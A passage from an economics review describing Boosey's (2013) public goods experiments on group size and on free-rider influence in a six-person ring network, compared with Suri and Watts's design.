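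Neither experiment was designed to vary group size. Boosey (2013), in *Essays on Information, Competition, and Cooperation*, varied it with 15 people at a time, who played ten rounds either in separate groups of three or five or on larger connected networks. The total return on a contribution, r, was the same in groups of three and five. Groups of five contributed more in total, but each player received slightly more from the pool in groups of three, so people in the smaller groups must have contributed slightly more each. Boosey advises caution about this comparison, partly because the sample was small and partly because individuals' behaviour did not change between group sizes in the way his model of their preferences predicted.

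In a separate experiment with six people in a ring, Boosey found signs of influence beyond direct neighbours. In matches with free-riders, the other players contributed more the further they were from a free-rider, and less overall the more free-riders there were. Contributions also rose with the number of people who always gave everything. However, Boosey identified free-riders by how they played in the same match, so some of them may have stopped contributing because their neighbours gave little. Suri and Watts chose the generous positions in advance, so their finding that generosity influenced only direct neighbours is stronger evidence.
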